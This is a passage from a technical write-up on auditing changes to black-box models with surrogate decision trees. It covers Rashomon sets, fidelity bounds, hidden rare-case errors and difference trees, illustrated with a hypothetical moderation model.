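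With the threshold at 0.13, for example, an unfinished tree with three leaves already has a penalty of 0.03. If one finished leaf gives the wrong output for 11% of the sample, the total is 0.14 and the algorithm stops extending that tree. It can discard more trees by also counting unavoidable errors, since any tree must get some posts wrong when posts with identical features have different labels. The remaining trees can still be too many to store one by one, so TreeFARMS groups subtrees that have the same objective.

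Xin and colleagues define the tolerance as a percentage of the best objective instead of a fixed amount. In the example, a 2% tolerance would raise the threshold from 0.11 to only 0.1122, so a reported tolerance of 0.02 may refer to very different sets in two audits.

McTavish and colleagues used TreeFARMS to count how many near-optimal trees are duplicates. They limited the trees to depth three, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a fixed tolerance of 0.02. One of their data sets, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 6,907 people released from prison and records whether police arrested them again within two years. COMPAS had 12,785 near-optimal trees on average. Many contained a final test with the same output on both sides, and removing those trees left 3,913. Comparing the remaining trees' formulas to find duplicates reduced the number to 2,135.

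Even 2,135 is too high. The formula method treats "older than 30" and "older than 40" as unrelated conditions, so it counts two trees as different if they disagree only about people who are over 40 but not over 30. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, link thresholds on the same feature, and only 641 distinct COMPAS trees remain. (They list the tolerance as 0.01, but their starting totals are identical to the earlier ones.)

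| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Without redundant final tests | Distinct formulas | Distinct after linking thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 | 641 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 | 436 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 | 4,267 |
| Credit repayment | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 | 752 |

Some of the remaining trees differ only on inputs that are nearly impossible. The newer method does not account for relationships between features, so it counts two breast-cancer trees as different even if they disagree only about cell nuclei with a large area and a small perimeter. An auditor should therefore also measure how often two trees disagree on inputs the model actually receives.

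Duplicates are common, but they explain only some of the differences between trees. If the COMPAS trees were spread evenly over the 641 distinct functions, two randomly chosen trees would be equivalent about once in 641 tries. The real spread is probably uneven, which would make matches more frequent. Still, an auditor who sees two different trees should not expect them to be the same rule in a different order.

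These counts are for trees that predict real outcomes, such as whether someone was arrested again, not for surrogates that predict a black-box model's outputs. TreeFARMS would work the same way with a model's outputs as labels, but the number of near-optimal trees could be quite different. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that having many equally accurate models is especially common in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending. Two people with identical records can have different outcomes, but a model with repeatable outputs treats identical inputs identically, so the Rashomon set of surrogates could be smaller. However, the moderation model uses the whole post and its surrogate tree uses only four features, so posts with the same four features can still get different decisions.

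### Faithful copies that disagree

Research on model stealing, in which an attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its answers, gives more direct evidence about imitating a model's outputs. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, tested whether a high-fidelity copy really behaves like the original. They trained one copy on each data set with each of two attack methods. They then made thousands of variants of each copy by dropout, which in this case randomly switched off 1% to 10% of the network's units.

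They measured ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the copy, and discrepancy, the largest disagreement rate between the copy and any single variant. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, the variants matched the original model on about 96% of images at every dropout rate. With one of the attacks, ambiguity rose from 30% to 72% as the dropout rate increased, but discrepancy stayed below 4.4%. On the task of predicting income from census data, discrepancy was 8% to 10% even at dropout rates of 3% or less.

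Ambiguity is a poor guide to how much two surrogates will differ, because an input counts as ambiguous if even one of the 5,000 variants for each dropout rate disagrees. An auditor compares only two surrogates, so discrepancy is more relevant. Discrepancy is a worst case, and most variants will be closer to the copy. Even so, differences of 4% to 10% between equally acceptable copies would exceed the 2% change the moderation company is looking for.

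Measures of racial disparity also differed among the variants, especially on two of the three census tasks. If an auditor uses a surrogate to check whether an intervention against bias worked, the estimated disparity could change even though the model has not.

The copies in this study were neural networks much too large to read. Small trees may behave differently. Baltz and colleagues also generated their variants around a single copy instead of repeating the attack. They consider their results conservative because separate attacks could produce copies that differ more from each other.

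Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, studied the related question of whether differences between explanations correspond to differences between models. They trained 85 models on each of two data sets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest. This left 16 models of California house prices and 27 of wine quality. They explained the models' predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear surrogate near a single case.

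When the explanations of two models rank different features first, each model should respond more strongly to the feature its own explanation ranks first. Spieker and his co-authors tested this by changing the features slightly and observing the predictions. With SHAP, the expected pattern was missing in 76% of such cases on the house data and 66% on the wine data, close to what random importance scores would give. The models really were different, but the explanations usually misdescribed how, so finding a real difference is not enough to justify an explanation's description of it. The test covered only 50 inputs per data set and explanations of single predictions, so it does not show how often global trees would fail in the same way.

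### When retraining alone changes the model

The black-box model is also one of many that training could have produced. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish developers' intentional choices, such as adding a bias-mitigation step because they understand its effect, from arbitrary ones, such as picking a random seed. Retraining usually involves both. When the moderation company adds examples of scams to the training data, it may also start from new random weights and process the data in a new order. All these choices affect the resulting model.

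*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the effects of random initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout during training. Changing the initial weights tended to alter explanations more than changing the data order or dropout did. It also produced more conflicting predictions, particularly on complex or tabular data. This suggests that an audit is more likely to be misled when developers retrain a model from scratch than when they fine-tune the existing weights, although fine-tuning still involves random choices.

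Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry experiments showed that retraining on resampled data can change more decisions than an intervention is meant to change. For example, a new seed might make the moderation model stricter about complaints. A surrogate tree could show that change accurately, but the auditor would be wrong to attribute it to the intervention.

The same problem affects attempts to make a model fairer. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that a model picked at random from a Rashomon set can be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one in the set. Retraining could therefore reduce discrimination by chance, and a company that added a bias-mitigation step at the same time might credit that step for the improvement.

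How much a model appears to have changed also depends on the method used to explain it. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia and tuberculosis. They first trained the networks with most layers frozen, then unfroze layers for fine-tuning. At both stages, they made heat maps of the regions in each image that mattered most to the network's classification. They measured how stable the explanations were by the overlap between the two maps, which is the area highlighted in both divided by the area highlighted in either.

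| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 77.7% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet201 | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| ResNet50V2 | 51.9% | 38.3% |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are two ways of computing the heat maps. InceptionV3 appears most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 comes last both times, although Elangovan and Ting describe the result as a complete reversal. The choice of method makes a big difference in some cases. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 72% with LayerCAM and 40% with Grad-CAM++.

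The heat maps changed even though the networks' labels did not. Elangovan and Ting used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. A surrogate tree fitted to those labels, with the same images and seed, would have been identical both times. Heat maps also depend on signals inside the network, which can change while the labels stay the same. The experiment is therefore evidence about image explanations, not surrogate trees. But trees also depend on choices of method, such as their maximum depth. A tree of depth five may show a change that a tree of depth three is too shallow to show, so readers can learn little from a claim that a model's surrogate is stable without knowing how the surrogate was fitted.

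### Reporting only what every good tree shows

If many trees are equally good, an auditor can report only what they all have in common. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) applies this rule to feature importance, making a statement only if it is true of every model in the Rashomon set. For example, to check whether a feature always has a positive effect, the method finds the feature's lowest effect in any model in the set. If that effect is above zero, the feature has a positive effect in every model.

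To apply the rule to a surrogate diff, the auditor would use the same posts to find one Rashomon set of trees for the old model and another for the new model. The auditor would then report a change only if it holds between every tree in the old set and every tree in the new one. For example, the auditor would report that the new model has started blocking posts with many links from new accounts only if every tree in the new set blocks such posts and no tree in the old set does.

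This gives strong protection against false alarms. Let d be the share of sampled posts on which the two models differ. Replacing the old model's outputs with the new model's changes any tree's objective by at most d. The tree that was best for the old model therefore gets worse by at most d, and the lowest objective available falls by at most d. That tree is then at most 2d above the new best. If 2d is no larger than the tolerance ε, the tree belongs to both sets, and no statement about it can be true in one set and false in the other. The auditor can therefore report a change only if

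d > ε/2.

With ε at 0.02, the auditor reports a change only if the models differ on more than 1% of the sample. In the earlier example, changing six decisions out of 10,000 replaced the root of the tree, but the auditor would report nothing under this rule. Re-batching would not normally cause a false alarm, since it changed less than 1% of decisions in the models that Usama and Qadir tested.

Predictively equivalent trees do not distort the rule when the statements are about outputs, because a statement that is true of one tree is also true of its duplicates. Duplicates can distort averages over a Rashomon set, because a decision function that can be written as many different trees is counted many times. In a simulation by McTavish and colleagues, removing duplicates brought one such average 22% to 23% closer to the true importance of each feature.

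Finding both sets can take a lot of time and memory. With a smaller leaf penalty and a tolerance of 15% of the best objective, Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees for COMPAS, so many that they suggest sampling from the set instead of storing it. A sample can't prove that a statement holds for every tree. In their 2026 speed tests, McTavish and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours and 100 gigabytes of memory for each set and left out any that needed more. TreeFARMS also requires yes-or-no features, so the auditor has to choose the possible thresholds in advance. Checking a whole set may not be feasible for other kinds of surrogate.

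The auditor may also have very little left to report. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), similarly accurate models of street scenes showed only low to moderate agreement on how to rank the features. *Can we Agree?* (2023), however, reports that explanations from different good models converge when the sample is large enough. An auditor can usually query a model many times, which should help. But if trees based on complaints and trees based on links imitate the model almost equally well, both will stay within a fixed tolerance however many posts the auditor collects.

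The most serious drawback is that the rule can miss the change the auditor is looking for. Suppose the best tree for the retrained moderation model has an extra test that separates new accounts from old ones among posts with many links. The extra leaf carries a penalty of 0.01, but the test corrects the output for the 2% of posts that the model now blocks. A tree without the test is therefore only 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 worse than the best. With ε at 0.02, that tree stays in the new set, so the new blocking rule does not hold in every tree and the auditor does not report it. The auditor gets the same result as if the model had not changed, even though the intervention worked as intended.

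A tolerance below 0.01 would exclude that tree but also weaken the protection against false alarms. At 0.005, a change in just over 0.25% of decisions could produce a report. No setting suits every audit, so the auditor should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, based on the smallest change that matters.

A change that passes this strict test may still come from retraining rather than the intervention, because the test only accounts for differences among surrogates of the same model. If a new random seed has made the model stricter about complaints, every good tree for the new model may show that change.

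Agreement among the trees can also be misleading, because they may all share the same weakness. Spieker and his co-authors found that LIME ranked the same feature first for about 97% of model pairs on the house data and more than 99% on the wine data. They caution that this could be because one feature really dominates or because LIME hides differences between the models. Small trees can hide differences too. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested sparse trees and another kind of global surrogate, and found that fidelity differed between subgroups by up to 13.5 percentage points. If the retrained moderation model wrongly blocked posts in a minority language, and none of the four features recorded language, every tree in both sets could miss the error.

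## How faithful a surrogate must be to show a change of a given size

A small tree rarely matches its model on every input, so the difference between two trees may not equal the change in the model. An auditor who knows how often each tree disagrees with its model can calculate the smallest and largest changes consistent with that difference.

### From two trees to two models

Call the old model f and its tree s, and call the new model g and its tree t. Four disagreement rates matter, all for the same distribution of posts:

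- e₀, between the old model and its tree (one minus the old tree's fidelity)
- e₁, between the new model and its tree
- D, between the two trees
- d, between the two models, which is what the auditor wants to know

Suppose the two models give different outputs for a post. Then the old tree is wrong about that post, or the new tree is wrong about it, or the trees disagree. If none of these were true, all four outputs would be the same. The share of posts on which the models disagree therefore can't exceed the other three shares added together:

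d ≤ D + e₀ + e₁

The same reasoning works with the trees and the models swapped. If the trees disagree about a post, then at least one of them is wrong or the models disagree, so D ≤ d + e₀ + e₁. Rearranging gives a lower limit:

d ≥ D − e₀ − e₁

If the right-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. Both limits come from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

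If both trees have 90% fidelity, the surrogate diff can differ from the real change by up to 20 percentage points. Suppose the two trees are identical, but the old tree is wrong about the old model's output on 10% of posts and the new tree is wrong about the new model's output on a different 10%. The surrogate diff is empty, yet the models disagree on 20% of posts. If instead the trees disagree on 20% of posts and each is wrong on a different half of them, the models may be identical. A surrogate diff of 20% or less therefore does not prove that the model changed.

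| Fidelity of each tree | Largest change that identical trees can hide | Possible change in the model if the trees differ on 2% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0–22% |
| 95% | 10% | 0–12% |
| 98% | 4% | 0–6% |
| 99% | 2% | 0–4% |
| 99.5% | 1% | 1–3% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 1.8–2.2% |

The middle column also gives the size that a surrogate diff must exceed to prove that the model changed at all. In the moderation example, the retraining changes 2% of decisions. If the trees also differ on 2% of posts, the auditor can prove a change only when the trees' fidelities average more than 99%. The most faithful of Craven and Shavlik's trees had 95.9% fidelity, and two trees with that fidelity could hide a change of 8.2%.

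The auditor also has to estimate each tree's error from a sample. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses an exact method to find the highest true disagreement rate that could plausibly have produced as few mismatches as the sample contains. If a tree and its model disagree on 10 of 1,000 held-out posts, for example, the measured fidelity is 99%, but the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true fidelity is above about 98.3%. With 10,000 posts, the measured fidelity must be about 99.2% for the auditor to be 95% confident that the true fidelity exceeds 99%. Estimating D is easier because the auditor can run the two trees on millions of posts without querying either model.

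Bazinet and his co-authors also show how much precision an argument can lose by going through a surrogate. To guarantee a limit on a neural network's error rate, they took the limit they could guarantee for a simpler network and added an upper limit on the disagreement between the two. For a network that classifies small photographs, this guaranteed an error rate of at most 35%, while the network's error rate on test data was 5.8%. The guarantee was correct but too loose to be of much use. A surrogate diff loses precision in this way twice, because it relies on two surrogates.

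By the triangle inequality, the new tree's error also can't exceed e₀ + D + d, so the models must disagree on at least e₁ − e₀ − D of posts. When the two trees are identical, any fall in fidelity is therefore a lower limit on the change in the model. In the earlier example where the leaf went on allowing posts, retraining changed 2% of decisions but not the tree. If the old tree had 95% fidelity and the new one has 93%, the auditor can conclude that at least 2% of decisions changed, even though the trees are the same. This requires enough data, because a fall of two percentage points is less than two standard errors with 1,000 held-out posts for each tree, but almost six with 10,000. The fall also doesn't show which posts the model now treats differently.

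### When the trees make the same mistakes

The limits describe the worst case, in which the two trees make their mistakes on different posts. Trees fitted to the same posts with the same method will often make many of the same mistakes. For example, both versions of the moderation model may block threats that contain no listed slur, while both trees wrongly output "allow" for these posts because none of the four readable features records threats.

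When there are only two possible outputs, mistakes that both trees make on the same post cancel out. Each model gives the opposite output to its tree, so the models disagree exactly when the trees do. Only posts that exactly one tree gets wrong can make the surrogate diff differ from the real change. If u is the share of such posts, the real change lies between D − u and D + u.

Suppose both trees have 95% fidelity. They are wrong on the same 4.5% of posts, and each is also wrong on a separate 0.5%, so u is 1%. If the trees differ on 2% of posts, the models differ on 1% to 3%, a much narrower range than the worst case of 0% to 12%.

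In the pneumonia experiment, two copies with 96% fidelity could in theory have disagreed on up to 8% of images, nearly twice the largest disagreement Baltz and colleagues measured. The copies were all variants of a single network, so they probably shared many mistakes.

The two trees' errors cancel least reliably when the trees look very different. If two splits are nearly tied, and the old tree has complaints at its root while the new one has links, the trees will tend to be wrong about different posts. The intervention can also cause new errors, as when the new model blocks scams but its tree still allows them.

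An auditor also cannot easily make use of cancellation. Measuring u requires the outputs of both models for the same posts, and an auditor who has those can count how often the models disagree without any trees. The worst-case limits are useful when the auditor has less, such as two published trees and a fidelity score for each, and so cannot know how many mistakes the trees share. High fidelity alone therefore does not establish how precisely a surrogate diff describes a change, so that precision has to be measured.

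### The cost of high fidelity

An auditor could try to avoid the problem by fitting larger surrogates. Herbinger and colleagues compared trees of different sizes in a simulation with three features. Each leaf held a linear formula instead of a single output. Trees with about two leaves reproduced 96.3% of the variation in a boosted-tree model's outputs on test data. Trees with about seven leaves reproduced 98.1%, and trees with about fourteen reproduced 99.1%. But an auditor using the largest trees would have to compare about fourteen formulas, and the simulated data were much simpler than a social network's posts.

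Surrogates of real models can be longer still. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, found that the language model's surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the clinical models' outputs, against 95.9% for the analyst's. But the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take in a description of that length at a glance. (Neither study measured the share of matching decisions, so their percentages can't go directly into the limits above.)

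For some models, perfect fidelity is possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted-tree model can be converted into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every input. With two such trees, e₀ and e₁ are both zero, so the trees disagree exactly as often as the models do. But even the smallest exact tree may be far too large to read. Checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is also NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

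A larger tree can't help if the surrogate lacks the information the model uses. The old moderation model blocks 60% of posts with more than two complaints and 10% of the rest. If the other three readable features didn't help separate blocked posts from allowed ones, the best tree would output "block" for the first group and "allow" for the second. Its fidelity would be 82.5%, and extra depth would not improve it. To do better, the auditor would need features that describe more of what the model responds to.

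### How average fidelity hides rare cases

Safety interventions often target rare inputs. The scams in the moderation example are 2% of traffic, so a tree that is wrong about all of them can still have 98% fidelity. In general, if a class of inputs makes up a share r of traffic and overall fidelity is F, fidelity on that class could be as low as 1 − (1 − F)/r, or zero if this is negative.

| Overall fidelity | Lowest possible fidelity on a class that is 2% of traffic | Lowest possible fidelity on a class that is 0.1% of traffic |
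|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 50% | 0% |
| 99.5% | 75% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% |

This is also a worst case, but small trees tend toward it because a rare kind of post affects the output only if it is the majority in some leaf. *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025) discusses evidence that trees grown until every leaf is uniform have the opposite bias and overestimate how common the rare class is, but a surrogate small enough to read has to stop growing long before that.

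One common remedy is balanced fidelity, which measures fidelity separately for each of the model's outputs and averages the results. It helps when the rare class is itself an output, but not when the rare cases are a small part of a larger output class. After the retraining, the moderation model blocks about 24.5% of posts, including the scams. A tree that misses every scam but makes no other mistakes matches the model on 92% of blocked posts and all allowed ones. Its balanced fidelity is therefore 96%, even though it fails on every post the retraining targeted.

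Balanced fidelity can also be misleading when most of the test cases are easy. *AtomEx* reports near-perfect scores on tests where the images the classifier rejected came from random classes and contained little that resembled a beagle or a school bus. When the rejected images came from the five classes closest to the target, fidelity fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses, where guessing would score 50%. An intervention that changed how the classifier treats dogs that look like beagles would therefore affect the images on which the surrogate was least reliable.

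The mistakes can also be more common for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* reports fidelity up to 21% lower for disadvantaged groups than for all cases together. The paper also proves a result that matters for audits of bias mitigation. With each block counted as 1 and each allow as 0, the tree's error on a post is its output minus the model's. The gap between two groups' block rates in the tree then differs from the gap in the model by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors.

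For example, suppose the moderation model blocks 20% of posts in each of two languages, but its tree blocks 20% in one language and 14% in the other. The tree shows a six-point disparity that the model does not have. If the tree fitted after an update does not make that error, the surrogate diff will show the disparity disappearing. Giving smaller groups more weight when fitting the surrogates reduced the differences in fidelity in some of the paper's experiments but did not eliminate them.

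A surrogate that misses very little of a model's behavior can still miss something important. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some of the surrogates matched their networks closely but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than the networks, and sometimes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of each network's behavior that the surrogate missed included much of what made the network more accurate.

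The most direct solution is to sample the rare inputs separately and calculate the limits for them alone. The retraining changes nearly every decision about posts with more than two links from week-old accounts. If both trees have 90% fidelity on those posts, they must disagree on at least about 80% of them, which proves that the models disagree on at least 60%. The auditor can therefore easily prove the change on the posts it targets, even if the trees can't prove it in ordinary traffic, where it affects only 2% of decisions. But the auditor has to know in advance which posts to collect, so this method is good for confirming an intended change but won't reveal an unintended one elsewhere.

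### A fidelity score belongs to one set of inputs

Fidelity is an average over the test set, so more common kinds of input affect it more. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* measured how much this averaging can hide. It trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, fitted a simple surrogate around each of 50 points where the network gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities, and compared the two models' probabilities at other nearby points.

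| Distance from the point explained | Share of test points | Average squared difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| More than 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 |

The surrogates were least accurate near the point they were supposed to explain. Their error over all test points was only half their error near that point, because just 4.3% of the test points were that close. These were local surrogates, each imitating a model around a single input, so the results do not show how large the effect would be for a global tree. But a global tree's fidelity is also a weighted average over regions, so it can be high even when the tree matches the model poorly in one of them.

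A surrogate may also fail on inputs unlike any in the sample. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by simplifying parts of a model instead of fitting a separate surrogate to it. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to close brackets in the right order. A Transformer's attention mechanism compares vectors to determine how much each earlier symbol influences the next prediction. They simplified this mechanism by compressing those vectors to as few as four dimensions.

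The simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do. Another simplification, which made the model attend to one earlier symbol at a time, instead did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

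Friedman and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern in models that complete computer code. Simplified models trained on Java matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, but they matched equally well on Java code that was nested more deeply than the training code. These models were very small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers on tasks where several different rules fit the training data perfectly. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar ones. But when the researchers disabled the parts of the model responsible for a pattern, they found that some patterns worked against the rule they predicted. Observations on familiar data can therefore help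 forecast a model's behavior even if they don't correctly explain how the model works.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests the remedy of adapting the explanation to the new inputs. Its explainers break a network's internal activity into simpler features. In a small test network, the mismatch between a fixed explainer and the network grew steadily as the inputs moved away from the original data, while an adapted explainer kept the mismatch close to zero. An auditor who has examples of the inputs that matter can similarly refit and retest a tree on them.

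For a surrogate diff, this means e₀, e₁ and D must all be measured on data from the same distribution. If an auditor measures fidelity on last year's posts and compares the trees on this year's, the limits no longer hold.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes a similar gap. It warns that a simplified version of a model can produce the same output as the model in a different way, so failing to find a mechanism for deception in the simplified version does not show that the model lacks one. The review suggests looking for a theoretical limit on how much the internal computation of the two can differ. The triangle inequality gives such a limit only for outputs.

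### Stable explanations can still be wrong

A repeatable tree may not be faithful. The simplest possible surrogate for the moderation model outputs "allow" for every post. Refitting it always gives the same result, and its fidelity to the old model is 77.5%, the share of posts that model allows. The surrogate stays the same after the model is retrained, and the only sign of the change is that its fidelity drops to 75.5%.

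*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither faithfulness nor stability guarantees the other. Its examples use linear surrogates, which multiply each feature by a coefficient and add up the results. If a model's output is the sum of two features, a linear surrogate can match it perfectly. But if the features have a correlation of 0.99, a small disturbance in the data can change the coefficients by 100 times as much, so the surrogate is faithful but unstable. In the opposite example, the output depends mainly on the square of a feature, and a linear surrogate has a stable coefficient but misses most of the pattern.

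Kim and colleagues also found both situations when they fitted linear surrogates to random forests trained on real data. They scored stability by how little the coefficients changed when they resampled the data, with 1 meaning no change. The surrogate for bike rentals had a stability of 0.89 but reproduced only 40% of the variation in the forest's outputs. The surrogate for California house prices reproduced 78% of the variation but had a stability of only 0.64. An auditor who refitted the bike surrogate would get much the same coefficients each time, even though they miss more than half of the variation in the forest's outputs.

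Explanations can also stay much the same while becoming less faithful. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studied this using card transactions, some of them fraudulent. Ozechi trained a model on the earliest 60% to flag unusual transactions, then applied it unchanged to four later periods. In each period, Ozechi ranked the features by how much they contributed to the model's decisions, then tested the ranking by replacing each transaction's five top-ranked features with typical values and measuring how much the model's score changed. A larger change meant a more faithful explanation.

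The rankings were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between consecutive periods, but the effect of replacing the top features fell by 9.1% from the first period to the last. Part of that fall might come from the transactions themselves, since replacing a value matters less if it was already close to typical. The study also covers only one data set, one kind of model and one explanation method, and it tests feature rankings instead of surrogate trees. It is therefore modest evidence that faithfulness declines over time, but it shows that a stable ranking does not rule out a decline.

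Ozechi then tested whether the original model's explanations still applied to models retrained on newer data. Replacing the features the old explanations ranked highest changed the new models' scores about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing random features. However, this change was only 72% to 77% as large as the change from replacing the top features in explanations made for the new models. An old explanation can therefore remain broadly right after retraining but omit part of what the new model relies on. If a surrogate tree looks the same before and after an intervention, the auditor still has to measure its fidelity to the new model.

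## Decision trees built to describe the difference between two models

The surrogate diffs discussed so far compare two trees, each fitted separately to one model. Researchers have also designed surrogates specifically for comparing models, hoping to get shorter and more reliable lists of differences. Some researchers checked these lists against the models' real disagreements, and these checks are the most direct evidence of whether a surrogate diff can be trusted.

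### From risk curves to paired rules

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, studied risk scores such as COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting whether someone will reoffend. They could not query the scoring model, but they had records of people's scores and of what those people went on to do. They trained one simple model to predict the scores and another to predict the outcomes, then looked for differences between the two.

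Because it was not obvious to them how to compare two decision trees, they used additive models. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values, so an auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and see how they differ at each age. Both curves are estimates, so Tan and colleagues put a 95% confidence interval around the difference. If the curves have heights s and o at some point, the variance of the difference there is

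Var(s − o) = Var(s) + Var(o) − 2Cov(s, o).

Both models were fitted to the same people, so an unusual sample tends to push both curves in the same direction. The covariance term subtracts this shared error. An auditor could use the same method to compare additive surrogates of a model before and after an intervention, and would then know how large a difference to expect from noise.

The COMPAS curves nearly matched for the number of prior offenses but differed for people over 70 and those aged 18 or 19. This is weak evidence about COMPAS itself, because neither the simple models nor a random forest imitated it well. Their typical error was about two points on a ten-point scale, and a statistical test suggested that the data lacked some of the features COMPAS uses.

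Tan and colleagues compared only one black-box model with real outcomes. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *What Changed?*, compared two black-box models, such as a model before and after retraining. They described each model with a set of if-then rules, then paired rules between the two sets to maximize the total similarity between partners. They found that a slightly different sample of training data could give rules with a very different structure, much as refitting does with trees.

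Their remedy, called grounding, adds a penalty whenever the second rule set drops a rule from the first. The penalty is a chosen fraction of the number of inputs. With 10,000 posts and a fraction of 0.01, the algorithm keeps an old rule unless dropping it would avoid more than about 100 errors.

Grounding made the rule sets more similar, but a large penalty can hide a real change. At a fraction of 0.1, the penalty equals 1,000 errors in 10,000 posts, so a rule that had become wrong for 200 of those posts could stay in the new set. Nair and colleagues saw this in their tests, where the highest penalty preserved rules that the data no longer supported. Lower penalties kept the rule sets similar without this problem.

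### Three ways to find the differences

*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) compares three tree-based designs. Each produces a list of diff rules, which are conditions that pick out inputs on which the two models should disagree.

The simplest design fits a separate tree to each model, then pairs the trees' paths as in Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's equivalence test. Each pair on which the trees disagree becomes a diff rule. Two trees of depth six can have 64 leaves each, giving 4,096 pairs to consider, and the list of rules can become very long when the trees split on different conditions.

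A direct difference tree describes where two models disagree, without using surrogates. The auditor runs both models on the same posts, labels each post "same" or "changed", and trains a tree to predict the label. As Balachandran points out, labeling requires no extra model runs if both models already process the traffic. In the moderation example, the auditor would label about 200 of 10,000 posts "changed", and the tree could isolate nearly all of them by testing whether a post has more than two links and whether the account is less than a week old. If the model has not changed and its outputs are repeatable, every label is "same" and the tree produces no rules.

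Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, use this design in a method called DeltaXplainer. It works in four steps:

1. Combine the training data of the two models.
2. Label each input according to whether the models disagree.
3. Fit a decision tree to these labels.
4. Turn each leaf that predicts disagreement into a rule, merging repeated tests on the same feature.

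Haldar and colleagues object that a direct tree shows where two models differ but not how the differences fit into the way either model makes decisions. Their joint surrogate tree consists of one tree for each model, with shared tests near the root. The algorithm runs both models on the same inputs. For each candidate test, it adds the impurity that would remain in the old model's outputs to the impurity in the new model's. The test with the lowest total is the best one to share.

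The algorithm then decides whether sharing is worthwhile. Let I₀ be the lowest impurity that any test could leave in the old model's outputs, I₁ the same for the new model's outputs, and J the lowest total for a shared test. The trees diverge if

I₀ + I₁ ≤ αJ,

where the auditor chooses α. Two tests chosen separately always do at least as well as a shared one, so I₀ + I₁ is never more than J. With α at 1, the trees therefore diverge at the root and become two separate surrogates. Lower values favor sharing. Suppose the best separate tests leave impurities of 0.10 and 0.12, and the best shared test leaves a total of 0.25. With α at 0.9, the trees diverge, because 0.22 is less than 0.225. With α at 0.8, they share the test, because 0.22 is more than 0.20.

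For their main experiments, Haldar and colleagues used a simpler condition that strongly favors sharing:

I₀ = 0 or I₁ = 0.

The trees then diverge only when one model's outputs are already uniform or a single test can sort them perfectly. For example, if the old moderation model allows every post with few complaints and more than two links, its tree outputs "allow" for the whole group, while the new model's tree tests account age and outputs "block" for accounts less than a week old. The diff rule is "few complaints, more than two links, and an account less than a week old", which describes the change the company intended.

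Haldar and colleagues give a real example from the breast-cancer data on cell nuclei, where they compared a logistic regression with a random forest. The trees diverge for tumors whose largest nuclei have a perimeter of at least 116.05. The forest's tree labels all of these malignant. The regression's tree labels some of them benign, namely those with a perimeter below 118.85 and a fractal dimension, a measure of how rough the outline is, below 0.1. The diff rule is therefore

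116.05 ≤ perimeter < 118.85 and fractal dimension < 0.1.

Using the same tests for both models removes one cause of false alarms. In the earlier example, six changed decisions were enough to give the new tree a different root. A joint tree gives both models the same root, so a near-tie between candidate tests for the root cannot make the models look different. Near-ties below the point where the two models' trees diverge still can, and a new sample could rearrange the whole joint tree.

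### How often the rules match real disagreements

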